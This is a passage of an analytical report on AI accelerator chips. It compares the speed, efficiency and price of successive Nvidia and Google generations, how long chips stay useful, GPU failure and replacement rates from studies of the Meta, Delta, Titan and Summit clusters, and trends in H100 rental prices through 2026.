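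If SemiAnalysis is right, the chip could still ship on time in 2027, in the existing rack design. Kyber, the denser rack, would then arrive in the same year as Feynman, which Nvidia describes as its next major architecture. Feynman could easily be delayed too, because Jon Peddie Research expects it to stack one GPU die on top of another, which Nvidia has not done before.

Google has been no slower to release new chips. *Lincoln AI Computing Survey (LAICS) and Trends* (Reuther, Michaleas and colleagues, 2025) lists four TPU versions that Google had released since the team's 2023 survey, from the fifth, sixth and seventh generations. The newest versions are quickly replacing older ones. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom, which supplies TPUs to Google, shipped roughly 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, about 65 percent more than in the second quarter and with twice the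 total computing power. The average chip shipped was therefore about 20 percent faster than a quarter earlier.

Yet in December 2025, analysts at Alpine Macro, an investment research firm, wrote that Google was still running seven- and eight-year-old TPUs at full utilisation (Ma, 2025, *What happens to old AI chips?*). The analysts didn't say how many, and Google may have kept only a small part of its original fleet. But those chips were still useful to Google after three or more newer generations had come out.

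### How much better each generation is

A fair comparison has to use the same number format for every chip, because AI chips can store each number in 32, 16, 8 or 4 bits, and shorter numbers are faster to process but less exact. The table uses Nvidia's datasheet ratings for 16-bit arithmetic and excludes the doubled speeds that Nvidia also quotes for data in which half the numbers are zero. Bandwidth is how fast the chip can read its own memory. The H100's release price comes from Epoch AI, and the other two prices are rough values from press reports.

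| Chip | Trillion 16-bit operations per second | Memory (GB) | Bandwidth (TB per second) | Power (watts) | Approximate price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100, 80 GB version | 312 | 80 | 2.04 | 400 | $15,000 |
| H100 | 989 | 80 | 3.35 | 700 | $34,000 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 2,250 | 192 | 8.0 | 1,000 | $35,000 |

Dividing each row by the one before gives the gain from one generation to the next.

| Step | Speed | Speed per watt | Speed per dollar | Bandwidth per watt |
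|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 to H100 | 3.2× | 1.8× | 1.4× | 0.9× |
| H100 to B200 | 2.3× | 1.6× | 2.2× | 1.7× |
| A100 to B200 | 7.2× | 2.9× | 3.1× | 1.6× |

Each new chip is much faster than the last, but it also draws more power and usually costs more, so performance per watt and per dollar improves less than speed. The per-dollar column is the least certain. If an A100 cost $10,000, as some reports said, the H100 offered no improvement per dollar. If a B200 costs $40,000, its per-dollar gain over the H100 falls from 2.2 to 1.9.

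Longer-term trends agree with these figures. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* reports that performance per dollar has doubled about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, and energy efficiency about every 2.7 years. The same overview also puts the efficiency gain at 40 percent a year, which would mean doubling in about two years. The chips in the table fit the slower rate, with efficiency rising about 30 percent a year from the A100 to the B200.

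How far an old chip has fallen behind also depends on the task. Reuther and colleagues note that generative AI models rely more on high memory bandwidth than earlier AI did. When a chatbot writes an answer, the chip often spends more time fetching the model from memory than calculating with it. On a task limited entirely by bandwidth, the H100 would be only about 1.6 times as fast as the A100, and slightly worse per watt. The B200 brought a much larger improvement for this kind of work, and its larger memory lets a big model run on fewer chips.

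In March 2025, Nvidia announced that a Rubin rack would run at 1.2 exaflops (1.2 billion billion operations per second) with 8-bit numbers and 3.6 exaflops with 4-bit numbers, according to GIXtools' *Nvidia details its GPU, CPU, and system roadmap*. The rack has 72 GPUs, so each would have about 3.7 times the 8-bit speed of a B200. Nvidia said the rack would be three times as fast as one built with Blackwell Ultra, which is newer than the B200.

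That is a large gain for about a year, but a Rubin GPU also draws more power than its predecessor, and the gain per dollar depends on the price. If a Rubin rack costs twice as much as a Blackwell Ultra rack, it delivers 1.5 times as much computing per dollar. Shilov (2026) reports in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* that rising costs have already led Nvidia to revise its pricing strategy for its 2028 financial year.

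### Why the headline multiples are larger

When Nvidia unveiled Blackwell, it claimed the chips could run very large language models with up to 25 times less cost and energy than Hopper. The table shows a 1.6-fold gain in performance per watt.

Part of the gap comes from the number format. Blackwell can calculate with 4-bit numbers, while Hopper's fast floating-point arithmetic stops at 8 bits. By Epoch AI's rule of thumb, halving the length of the numbers doubles the speed, which raises 1.6 to 3.2. The effect can be larger, since the planned Rubin rack was rated three times as fast at 4 bits as at 8. A buyer benefits only if the model still works well with shorter numbers.

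Changes in number format also affect independent comparisons. Epoch AI calculates that the H100 performs seventeen times as much computation per dollar as the P100, Nvidia's leading chip in 2016. Doubling every 2.5 years for six years would give a factor of only about five. The seventeenfold gain is close to the ratio of the H100's 8-bit speed to the P100's 16-bit speed. With 16-bit numbers on both chips, the gain is about half as large. Epoch AI thinks developers have now captured most of the easy gains from shorter numbers, so this part of the gain will be hard to repeat.

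That still leaves a factor of about eight between 3.2 and 25. Most of it probably comes from comparing a whole rack with smaller servers on a task that suits the rack. A very large model doesn't fit into one server with eight H100s, so several servers have to exchange data over a comparatively slow network, and their chips spend much of the time waiting. A Blackwell rack connects 72 GPUs with fast links and avoids most of that waiting. This helps a company that wants quick answers from a huge model, but would make little difference to one running a small model that fits on one chip.

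The baseline can also be something other than the previous chip. At the Taipei event, Huang claimed 25 times more performance per watt for GPUs combined with CPUs, but Caulfield's account makes clear that the comparison was with CPUs alone. The claim therefore doesn't show how fast a GPU becomes outdated. The figures are also not quite consistent, since a hundredfold speedup for three times the power would be a 33-fold gain in performance per watt, not 25-fold.

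Some of the large multiples claimed for new chips reflect real gains, though. Epoch AI's index of inference performance (how well chips run finished models) counts memory and communication between chips as well as computing speed. By this index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its total 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. Newer chips therefore improved more at this work than their rated speeds suggest, and a stock of older chips may be worth less for running AI agents than its total in H100-equivalents implies.

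### How long chips stay at the frontier

In March 2025 Epoch AI published a measurement of how long chips are used to train the largest models. Its "frontier lifespan" runs from a chip's release to the publication of the last known frontier model trained on it. A frontier model is one that was among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. Epoch AI matched its databases of AI models and chips, left out consumer graphics cards, and found 149 frontier models trained on 14 chip designs.

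The researchers then left out any chip design that had been used to train a frontier model in the previous seven months, counting it as still in use at the frontier. They chose seven months because 95 percent of the gaps between successive frontier models trained on the same design were shorter than that. This rule removed two designs.

| Chip designs | Number | Median frontier life | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
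| V100 (2017) and later | 5 | 3.9 years | 2.3 to 4.5 years |
| Before the V100 | 7 | 2.6 years | 0.6 to 3.7 years |
| All | 12 | 2.7 years | 0.6 to 4.5 years |

Epoch AI puts more weight on the later group because industrial-scale training began with the V100. The later designs trained an average of 9.3 frontier models each, compared with 2.1 for the earlier ones. Five designs is still a very small sample, so one or two unusual chips could move the median a good deal. Leaving out chips still in use can also make lifespans look too short, because it excludes any design that is lasting unusually long.

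But 3.9 years slightly overstates the time to the end of the last training run, because developers often publish a model weeks or months after they finish training it. Epoch AI also couldn't identify the chips used to train 24 frontier models. It judged that 15 of these could not have changed the result, which leaves nine that might have.

Repeating the exercise for all notable models, including smaller ones, gave a median life of only 2.1 years for designs since the V100. A chip that can train the largest models can also train smaller ones, but the wider group includes less popular designs that appear in only a few models and then drop out of the data, which lowers the median. The longest life in that group was 6.5 years. The 2.1-year median is therefore poor evidence that successful chips stop being useful after two years.

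Frontier life also differs from the useful life in a company's accounts because it starts at the chip's release rather than its purchase. Going by the median, a company that bought a chip two years after release could expect only 1.9 years of frontier training from it. If the company spreads the cost over six years, the chip has to spend most of that time on other work, such as answering customers' requests.

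All five later designs came out before annual releases began, so newer chips may leave the frontier sooner. But chips leave the frontier partly because the largest training runs keep growing and labs build new clusters for them. An older chip could still train a model as large as before, but that model would no longer be in the top ten. If a stall stopped training runs from growing, chips might stay at the frontier longer.

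### Does a new chip every year mean a one- or two-year life?

A new release gives a company another chip it could buy, but the chips it already has run as fast as before. The company is worse off only if customers start paying less for the old chips' work, or if those chips take up space or electricity that better ones could use.

How much value older chips lose depends on how fast computing gets cheaper, whatever the release schedule. If performance per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, a company releasing chips every two years has to improve it 1.74-fold with each release, and one releasing them every year only 1.32-fold. After four years, both have improved it about threefold.

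One can put a rough ceiling on an old chip's value by asking what the same amount of new computing power would cost:

cost of equal new capacity = original price × 0.5^(years since purchase ÷ doubling time in years)

The table applies this to the $40,000 chip from the earlier examples, first with the historical doubling time of 2.5 years and then with a doubling time of one year.

| Years since purchase | Equal new capacity, doubling every 2.5 years | Equal new capacity, doubling every year | Book value, six-year life | Book value, three-year life |
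|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $30,300 | $20,000 | $33,333 | $26,667 |
| 2 | $23,000 | $10,000 | $26,667 | $13,333 |
| 3 | $17,400 | $5,000 | $20,000 | $0 |
| 4 | $13,200 | $2,500 | $13,333 | $0 |
| 5 | $10,000 | $1,250 | $6,667 | $0 |
| 6 | $7,600 | $625 | $0 | $0 |

At the historical rate, the cost of buying the same capacity new stays fairly close to the old chip's book value under a six-year life. An informed buyer would usually pay less than this for the old chip, because it uses more power for the same work and has fewer years left. The calculation therefore shows that yearly releases alone can't justify a life of one or two years, though it doesn't prove that six years is right.

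If computing per dollar doubled every year, the critics would have a strong case. The same capacity would cost a quarter of what the owner paid after two years, and an eighth after three. Rubin could start such a change if its price has risen much less than its speed. One generation isn't enough to establish a new trend, but Rubin's price per unit of computing is better evidence for the critics' case than Nvidia's release dates.

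Falling rents can shorten a chip's economic life even if it works perfectly. Suppose a B200 rents for $4.60 an hour and does 2.3 times the work of an H100. A customer who cares only about cost per unit of work would pay at most $2.00 an hour for the H100. If more B200s come onto the market and their rent falls to $2.30, an H100 can earn at most $1.00 an hour. Its running costs have not changed, so its profit falls by more than half.

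Rents can also rise when chips are scarce. According to Observer, Kress said in November 2026 that rents for the B300 had risen more than 60 percent since its introduction and that customers renewing multiyear Hopper rentals were paying up to twice their original rate. The doubled rate may apply only to the best contracts, and Nvidia benefits when its old chips look valuable. But if its yearly releases had made Hopper obsolete within two years, customers would not have renewed at higher rates.

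The critics can also be right when electricity is scarce. A B200 does nearly three times as much computing as an A100 with the same electricity, which may be reason enough for an owner who can't get more power to replace a working A100. The new chips still cost money, though, and an owner with spare power can run both.

### Software makes old chips more productive

Real programs rarely reach a chip's maximum rated speed. Software can bring them closer to it by keeping the processor busy while data moves, or by grouping many users' requests together. It can also cut the number of calculations needed for each answer. These improvements let the same hardware produce more.

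The Alpine Macro analysts wrote that software can raise the A100's performance to two or three times its initial level. Nvidia has claimed a similar gain from its NIM software, saying that the same hardware running Meta's small Llama 3 model generated up to three times as many tokens (pieces of text) with NIM as without it. A company that had already tuned its own software would gain less.

Independent measurements are becoming easier to get. SemiAnalysis runs public inference tests every night and records how the results change as software improves, according to Tom's Hardware's *InferenceMax AI benchmark tests software stacks, efficiency, and TCO*. Because a chip's hardware stays the same from test to test, any lasting rise in its score must come from software.

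Better software does not necessarily help an old chip keep up with a new one. If an update doubles the output of both the A100 and the B200, the B200 is still ahead by the same ratio, and rental prices may fall because there is more computing to sell. Engineers also have more reason to tune their programs for new chips, and an A100 can't use methods that depend on 8-bit floating-point arithmetic. But better software does increase the amount of work an existing stock of chips can do. A thousand A100s running twice as efficiently as when they were new can serve twice as many users, though they still count as the same number of H100-equivalents.

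## How often AI chips fail under heavy load

In the examples so far, chips keep working until their owners remove them, but some critics doubt that they last that long. Richard Jarc estimates a life of one or two years, partly because he thinks AI chips wear out quickly. If most chips broke within three years, a stall of that length would leave few working chips to restart with.

The most alarming figures come from counting faults that chips recover from. There are far fewer counts of chips that owners had to replace. The best recent replacement counts are very low, but the operators of one large supercomputer had to replace thousands of GPUs because of a defective part.

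### Errors, interruptions, repairs and replacements

"GPU failure" can mean several different events. An error is a fault that the chip or its software detects, such as a bit in memory that has flipped from 0 to 1. An interruption is an unplanned stop in a job, whether a chip, a cable or a software bug caused it. A repair takes a machine out of service until someone fixes it. A replacement swaps out a chip that has permanently failed. How long the installed stock lasts depends on the replacement rate, which is the share of chips that owners replace in a year.

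Data-centre GPUs can correct a single flipped bit in memory. Two flipped bits in the same small block of memory make a double-bit error, which the GPU can detect but not correct, and the program using that memory usually crashes. An A100 or H100 can then replace the faulty row of memory with a spare one at its next reset and be used again.

Such faults waste a lot of computing time in large training jobs because the GPUs work in step. When one GPU drops out, thousands of others stop, and the whole job restarts from its last saved copy. If every GPU is equally reliable, a job on 16,000 of them stops about 16 times as often as a job on 1,000.

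Restarting on the same hardware often fixes a failure. *Leto* (2026) reports that this resolved 22.7 percent of failures in 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. In a separate study of 256 GPUs, the share was 73 percent. Not all of the other failures destroyed a chip, since *Leto* classes a failure as "fatal" even if the GPU only needs a reset.

Counting every interruption as a dead chip can greatly overstate how often chips fail. Meta recorded more than 40 interruptions in two weeks while training its OPT language model on 992 A100s, according to the survey *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024). At that rate, there would be over 1,000 interruptions a year, or more than one per GPU. If each one had killed a chip, Meta would have had to replace the equivalent of the whole cluster within a year.

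### The Google architect's "three years at most"

In October 2024 an anonymous technology investor who posts as Tech Fund quoted an unnamed architect of generative AI systems at Google on GPUs under constant heavy use: "I think the lifespan will be three years at most." The claim spread widely through Shilov's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* on Tom's Hardware. Shilov wrote that cloud companies keep their GPUs busy 60 to 70 percent of the time, and that at that rate a GPU would typically last one to two years, or three at most. He added that the site could not verify the architect's identity.

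In *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, Goedecke, a software engineer, infers that the quotation probably comes from a paid interview. Tech Fund had posted similar screenshots from Tegus, a company that pays industry insiders to answer investors' questions. He thinks such interviews reward people for sounding confident, and that someone who knew how often Google retires its GPUs would have given the rate. A paid expert can still be right, but the estimate isn't backed by any data that others can check.

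The architect may have used "lifespan" to mean how long a GPU is worth running rather than how long it lasts before it physically fails. Shilov read it as physical wear and found the claim plausible because modern GPUs use 700 watts or more, which puts real stress on the silicon.

If every GPU broke within three years, the owner of a fleet of mixed ages would have to replace at least a third of it every year. The first H100s would have broken by late 2025, yet customers were still renewing rentals of Hopper chips in late 2026. Amazon's cloud chief said in February 2026 that the company had never retired an A100 server, as Goedecke notes.

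### Interruptions in Meta's training runs

Shilov also cited Meta's training of its largest Llama 3 model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on the model, covers 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s. The job stopped 466 times. Meta had planned 47 of these stops, for maintenance or changes to the training run. The other 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours.

| Cause of unexpected interruption | Count |
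|---|---|
| Faulty GPU | 148 |
| GPU's high-bandwidth memory | 72 |
| Other GPU faults, including silent data corruption | 48 |
| Software bugs | 54 |
| Network switches and cables | 35 |
| Unplanned server maintenance | 32 |
| Everything else | 30 |

Meta reports that faulty GPUs caused 148 of the 419 interruptions, which it gives as 30.1 percent, but 148 is 35.3 percent of 419. The counts add up correctly, so the percentage is probably wrong. The same error seems to have lowered Meta's figure for all GPU faults, which is 58.7 percent in the text but 64 percent when calculated from the counts.

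The first two rows together contain 220 interruptions, which one can convert to a yearly rate:

events per 100 chips a year = 100 × (events ÷ chips) × (365 ÷ days observed)

= 100 × (220 ÷ 16,384) × (365 ÷ 54) ≈ 9.1

Shilov made the same calculation, called the result an annual failure rate of about 9 percent, and tripled it to get 27 percent over three years. But the 220 events were interruptions, and one bad GPU can cause several before anyone finds it. Some of the GPUs may have needed only a reset. Meta's engineers had to do significant manual work only three times, because software handled the other restarts. That count doesn't measure replacements either, since software can move a job off a broken server and leave the server for technicians to fix later. The replacement rate could be well under 9 percent. It could also, in principle, be somewhat higher than 9 percent, because the record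 leaves out GPUs that broke while they were not part of the job.

Even on the harshest reading, the Llama 3 data don't support a three-year maximum. If Meta lost 9 percent of its remaining chips every year, 75 percent would still work after three years and 57 percent after six. Shilov expects GPUs to fail more often after their first year, which would lower both figures, but he gives no data for this.

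Meta's interruption rate later fell. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day for a recurring training job on about 32,000 GPUs. If each server held eight GPUs, that is about 10 interruptions per 100 GPUs a year, compared with 17 for the whole Llama 3 record. GPU memory caused 155 of the 678 interruptions, and faulty GPU computation caused another 50. Together, these two causes produced about 3 interruptions per 100 GPUs a year, a third of the corresponding Llama 3 figure. Another 122 interruptions came from devices attached to the servers' internal data links, including storage drives with a firmware bug and GPUs that reported errors. Counting all of these would raise the rate to about 5.

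Salpekar and colleagues credit the improvement in GPU computation partly to fixes for particular faults and partly to "aggressive isolation of misbehaving GPUs". Isolating a GPU stops it from interrupting the job, but the owner can't use it until someone repairs it. The interruption rate could therefore fall while GPUs are still dropping out of use. A few bad machines can also inflate the count of interruptions. In the same data, 37 interruptions from corrupted numbers came from just seven servers.

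Salpekar and colleagues use "replacement" to mean handing a failed GPU's work to a standby that is already running in the data centre. This can happen many times a day without anyone buying a chip. With 100,000 GPUs, they expect a failure every 18 minutes, which is more often than the larger number of GPUs alone would explain. At that rate, the older recovery method takes so much time that the job does useful work only 44 percent of the time. This is a serious problem for a company trying to finish a training run, but we can't infer much from it about how many chips the company will have in five years.

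IBM found hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month in its AI clusters, and many of the failures needed repair by the manufacturer, according to *ReviveMoE* (2026). That is 24 to 60 failures a year per 100 units. If the units are whole servers, the figure also covers processors, disks, network cards and power supplies, and the rate per GPU would be several times lower. Repaired servers return to the stock, but in a stall an owner might stop paying for repairs. Servers with one cheap broken part could then stay out of use along with all their working GPUs.

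### Six replacements on Delta

The operators of Delta, a supercomputer at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, recorded both errors and physical replacements, which makes its data especially useful here. In *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) analysed Delta's logs from October 2022 to March 2025, which include the H100s from October 2024.

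| | A100 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 448 | 608 |
| Days observed | 895 | 146 |
| Average utilisation | 51% | 41% |
| Critical errors | 14,821 | 1,821 |
| GPUs replaced | 4 | 2 |
| Errors per GPU a year | 13.5 | 7.5 |
| Replacements per 100 GPUs a year | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Delta's A100s had about 3,700 critical errors for every GPU the operators replaced. Only four of the 448 A100s died within the 895 days, whereas most would have died if GPUs typically lasted one or two years.

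Six replacements are too few to give precise rates. By the usual statistical test, the A100 figures fit any underlying rate from about 0.1 to 0.9 percent a year, and the H100 figures fit anything from 0.1 to 3 percent, so the data can't show that H100s need replacing more often. Delta's GPUs were also in use only about half the time, less than those in a busy AI data centre. But Delta's replacement rate would have to be dozens of times higher to reach a third of the fleet a year, and doubling the workload is unlikely to raise it that much.

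More than half of the A100 errors, and nearly all of the H100 errors, came from the unit that manages access to memory. These errors can happen when a program tries to use an invalid address or when Nvidia's driver has a bug. Another 3,857 A100 errors came from a small helper processor that does some of the driver's work. The H100s had only three, perhaps because Nvidia had improved the driver and packaged the chips more closely with the CPU.

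Cui and colleagues found that the H100's memory was less reliable than the A100's, with an uncorrectable error about once in 10 years of operation per chip, compared with once in 32 years. Most of the difference comes from the amount of memory, which is 96 gigabytes on Delta's H100s and 40 on its A100s; the error rate per gigabyte differed much less. The H100 also has fewer spare memory rows per gigabyte, because both models can replace at most 512 faulty rows. Eight attempts to swap in a spare row failed on H100s and none on A100s.

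The operators replaced two H100s that had uncorrectable memory errors and had failed to swap in spare memory rows, and four A100s that would not start up. Other GPUs were put back into use, though sometimes slowly. One memory error took an H100 server out of service for 19 hours, and another for two minutes. On average, a server was unavailable for 9 or 10 minutes a day.

### Titan's corroding resistors

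Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, ran from 2012 to 2019, long enough to show what happens to GPUs after their third year. It had 18,688 GPUs, and *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues, 2020) analysed more than 100,000 years of combined GPU operation. Titan's operators had to rework its GPU hardware three times, twice because of the mechanical assembly and once because of the circuit boards.

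Titan's GPUs began to fail unexpectedly in 2016 because a resistor on their boards was corroding and forming silver sulphide, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer*, a summary of the same research. In *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data*, Min, Hong and colleagues (2023) counted failures among the GPUs installed in Titan before 2016.

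| Outcome | GPUs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Double-bit memory error | 3,093 | 16% |
| Lost connection to the CPU | 1,127 | 6% |
| No such failure seen | 15,099 | 78% |
| Total | 19,319 | 100% |

Both kinds of failure were typical signs of a bad resistor and often led the operators to replace the GPU. Failures peaked when the GPUs were around 3.5 years old, and memory errors peaked again later.

The 78 percent includes GPUs that the operators removed before they could fail, so it is not a survival rate. Titan used more than 30,000 GPUs in all, so the operators must have installed more than 10,000 from 2016 onwards, enough to fill over half of the machine. Most of these were probably part of the circuit-board rework. This is the pessimists' best evidence, since one cheap component seems to have forced the operators to replace thousands of GPUs in their fourth year or soon after.

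Survival analysis, a method from medical research, can allow for GPUs that leave early. Suppose 20 of 1,000 GPUs fail in their first year and the operators remove another 200 that still work. In the second year, 39 of the remaining 780 fail. The chance of surviving both years is then

(1 − 20 ÷ 1,000) × (1 − 39 ÷ 780) = 0.98 × 0.95 = 93.1%

Counting 59 failures among the original 1,000 GPUs would give a survival rate of 94.1 percent, which is too high because it treats the removed GPUs as survivors, when nobody saw whether they would have failed later. The method assumes that the removed GPUs were no more likely to fail than the ones that stayed. If operators replaced the GPUs most at risk first, the survival estimate would be too high.

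Goedecke read the survival curves for the GPUs in the lowest third of Titan's cabinets. More than 95 percent of them survived three years. More than 90 percent of the lowest GPUs in this group survived six years, as did more than 60 percent of the highest. He chose the lowest third to leave out GPUs with poor cooling, so these rates overstate survival across the whole machine.

In *Modeling Spatially Correlated Failure-time Data Under Two Distance Functions*, Clark, Min and colleagues (2025) expected more failures among the higher GPUs in Titan's cabinets because the cooling units were at the bottom and the air was warmer near the top. The laboratory found that failures were strongly related to heat and to how much work the scheduling software gave each GPU. As a result, a defect that every board shared caused some GPUs to fail years before others.

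### Memory errors on Summit

Titan's successor at Oak Ridge, Summit, had 27,756 water-cooled V100 GPUs. In *Understanding GPU Memory Corruption at Extreme Scale*, Oles, Schmedding and colleagues (2024) studied its memory errors from January 2020 to May 2022. They found 295 double-bit errors on 112 GPUs, or 0.4 percent of Summit's GPUs. One GPU had about a tenth of these errors. Of the 33 GPUs with more than one double-bit error, 11 ended up out of service.

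The number of double-bit errors stayed steady from month to month, although Summit's GPUs were approaching four years old by the end. Another type of error surged soon after an update to Summit's operating system. When a block of memory goes bad, the driver tries to stop programs from using it, and the log records each failed attempt. The log contains 35,791 of these records for the whole period, but the total is a poor measure of wear because most of them came from a single job that kept returning to the same bad memory.

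Oles and colleagues also compared the power use and temperature of GPUs before an error with those of randomly chosen GPUs in normal operation. Over the 15 minutes before a double-bit error, power use had typically varied by 33 watts more than normal. This was the only one of the 90 measurements to pass a strict test designed to avoid chance findings. Temperature had little or no effect of its own, even though some GPUs occasionally reached 80 to 90°C.

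GPUs that had worked harder over their lifetimes also seemed more prone to errors. Oles and colleagues compare this to a car's mileage. The evidence is weaker here, because no single lifetime measurement passed the strict test, and they had to combine two to get the result. The comparison included only 94 errors, too few to settle how much heavy use shortens a GPU's life.

### Early failures and late wear-out

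Engineers often describe the failure rate of electronic equipment as a bathtub curve. The rate starts high as parts with manufacturing or installation faults fail, then stays low for some years and rises again as parts wear out. Chips wear out partly because electric current slowly shifts the metal atoms in their wiring, and repeated heating and cooling can crack solder joints or loosen contacts.

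Several AI clusters have had trouble early on. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) says the Salamandra language models were trained on a brand-new cluster, which made faulty GPUs more likely. *SIGMA* (2025) reports that frequent faults kept part of a cluster of recently introduced accelerators unavailable during training. Delta's failures to swap in spare memory rows also came early in the H100s' service. Extrapolating a new cluster's failure rate over six years can therefore make its chips seem more fragile than they are.

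Summit's steady error counts fit the flat middle of the curve, though they cover only memory errors. Titan's peak at 3.5 years looks more like wear-out. But most of Titan's older GPUs were about the same age, so it's hard to tell whether they failed because of their age or because something in the building's air changed around 2016. Few of the newer GPUs failed, but none was much older than 3.5 years when Titan shut down.

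A good record over three years therefore doesn't guarantee one over six. A common formula for survival is

share still working at age t = e^(−(t ÷ c)^k)

where c sets the timescale and k sets how the failure rate changes with age. The rate falls over time if k is below 1, stays constant if k is 1 and rises if k is above 1. Suppose three groups of chips each lose 3 percent in their first three years, but with different values of k.

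| k | Lost by year 3 | Lost by year 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant failure rate) | 3% | 6% |
| 3 (rising) | 3% | 22% |
| 5 (rising steeply) | 3% | 62% |

These values of k are only examples. Someone who saw only the total losses by year three couldn't tell the groups apart, even though one of them would lose most of its chips in the next three years.

### Whether higher power draw shortens a chip's life

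Newer chips draw more power, up from 400 watts for the A100 to 1,000 for the B200. The 2024 survey of training methods says two likely reasons for the high error rates of the A100 and H100 are that they use more power than earlier chips and that Nvidia developed and delivered them in a hurry. It doesn't separate the effects of the two.

So far, comparing the A100 and H100 gives little evidence that higher-power chips fail more often. Delta's H100 servers ran for an average of 292 hours between errors, almost twice as long as its A100 servers. *TrainMover* (2024) cites an earlier report on a different fleet, which also found that H100s ran twice as long between failures as A100s. The H100's weak point on Delta was its memory, mostly because of its greater capacity.

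A chip that uses more power doesn't have to run hotter if its cooling improves too. The difference in cooling may explain why heat mattered on Titan, where air cooled the GPUs, but hardly affected memory errors on water-cooled Summit. The two studies also looked at different problems, and high temperatures can speed up corrosion without making memory errors more likely.

Sudden changes in power use may matter more, if Summit's results carry over to newer chips. During Llama 3's training, tens of thousands of GPUs sometimes paused or resumed work together, which changed the data centre's power use by tens of megawatts. Chips answering a steady stream of customer requests would probably go through fewer such swings. Chips moved from training to this work after a stall might therefore last longer, though nobody has measured the difference.

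### Chips that are switched off

Switching a chip off stops the kinds of wear that need electric current or repeated heating, but a chip that is idle and still powered can have errors. On Summit, 72 of 166 independent double-bit errors occurred on GPUs that no job was using.

Corrosion can continue without power. The silver in Titan's resistors reacted with sulphur, and sulphur compounds in the air can corrode a stored board as well as a running one. Heat and heavy use were linked to earlier failures on Titan, so a board stored in cool, clean, dry air would probably last longer than one in service. Damp storage could be worse than normal operation, especially for equipment with coolant left in its pipes.

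The Titan, Summit and Delta studies all followed machines in service, so they provide no failure rate for GPUs in storage. Failures in storage would also be hard to notice until someone turned the machines back on. The four A100s that Delta's operators replaced had all failed to start up, a kind of fault that would go unnoticed in a machine that was switched off. An owner who wanted to be able to restart a stored fleet could test a sample of servers every few months, which would take some power and staff time.

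### Blackwell and later chips

The oldest Blackwell systems have been in service for less than two years, and Rubin systems for only a few months, so no data yet show how either will wear as it ages. Running a million new chips for one year would produce a million chip-years of data but would not show their failure rate in the sixth year. The H100 has a longer history, but its volume shipments began only a little over four years ago.

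Failure rates for older chips may not apply to newer ones. A B200 has 192 gigabytes of memory, twice as much as Delta's H100s, so it may have more memory errors unless Nvidia has made each gigabyte more reliable or added more spare rows. A Blackwell rack also links 72 GPUs and relies on liquid cooling, so a leak or a faulty connection could take many working chips out of service at once. Those chips could return to use after a repair if the owner still had the parts and a reason to pay for the work.

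## What older chips have rented and sold for

Few AI chips seem to break in their first three years, so how long owners keep them depends mostly on how much income the chips bring in. Rents for Nvidia's H100 fell for more than two years, which seemed to strongly support Burry and other critics who say the useful lives assumed for chips are too long. Rents rose again in 2026, even for the A100, which dates from 2020.

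### Posted prices and contract prices

A customer who rents a chip on demand pays a posted hourly price and can stop at any time. Interruptible, or spot, rental lets the cloud company take the chip back when it needs it. A contract fixes the price for months or years. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, most rentals are contracts of six months or longer, at negotiated prices that rarely appear online. Many published indices use on-demand or spot listings instead.

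Critics often put the fall in H100 rents at about 70 percent. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans*, for example, gives a drop from over $8 an hour to around $2.50. The $8 looks like a list price from the H100's first year on the market. In mid-2023 Amazon often listed a server with eight H100s at more than $60 an hour, or $7.50 per chip, according to IntuitionLabs. Customers who signed one-year contracts in the first half of 2023 paid only $2.70 to $3.40 an hour per chip.

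The contract prices come from the price history in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. The table gives H100 rents in dollars per hour. The composite index combines market prices with contract surveys and gives the largest cloud companies extra weight.

| Period | Composite index | On demand | One-year contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | – | – | 2.70–3.40 |
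| Second half of 2023 | 6.62 | – | 2.65–3.30 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 3.91 | 2.85–3.15 | 1.90–2.10 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 3.34 | 2.50–3.00 | 1.80–2.10 |
| October 2025 | 2.84 | 2.20–3.00 | 1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | 2.82 | 2.20–3.00 | 1.50–2.05 |
| March 2026 | 2.80 | Sold out | 2.00–2.70 |
| April 2026 | – | Sold out | 2.10–2.70 |

The midpoint of the one-year range fell 44 percent, from $3.05 in early 2023 to $1.70 in October 2025, well short of a 70 percent drop. By April 2026 it had risen 41 percent to $2.40.

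The composite index hardly changed between October and March, while one-year contracts became much more expensive. Cloud companies usually leave their on-demand prices unchanged for long periods and let the chips sell out, so a customer watching posted prices might not have noticed the shortage until they tried to rent chips.

Silicon Data runs another widely quoted index, based on hourly rents from about 100 sources. Crosley (2025), in *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse*, reports that the index for the H100 fell from $3.06 an hour in September 2024 to $2.36 in June 2025. It was $2.10 on 17 December 2025. A Russian news report, *Какая амортизация GPU?*, gives figures of just under $2 in January 2026 and close to $3 by August.

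The apparent rise in rental prices can depend a good deal on which measures are compared. In mid-October 2026 an index of completed rentals from neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in AI, such as CoreWeave) stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised on-demand price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Compared with Silicon Data's $2.10 in December, the first is a rise of 30 percent and the second a rise of 68 percent. The 30 percent figure is closer to what customers paid, but it still compares two different indices.

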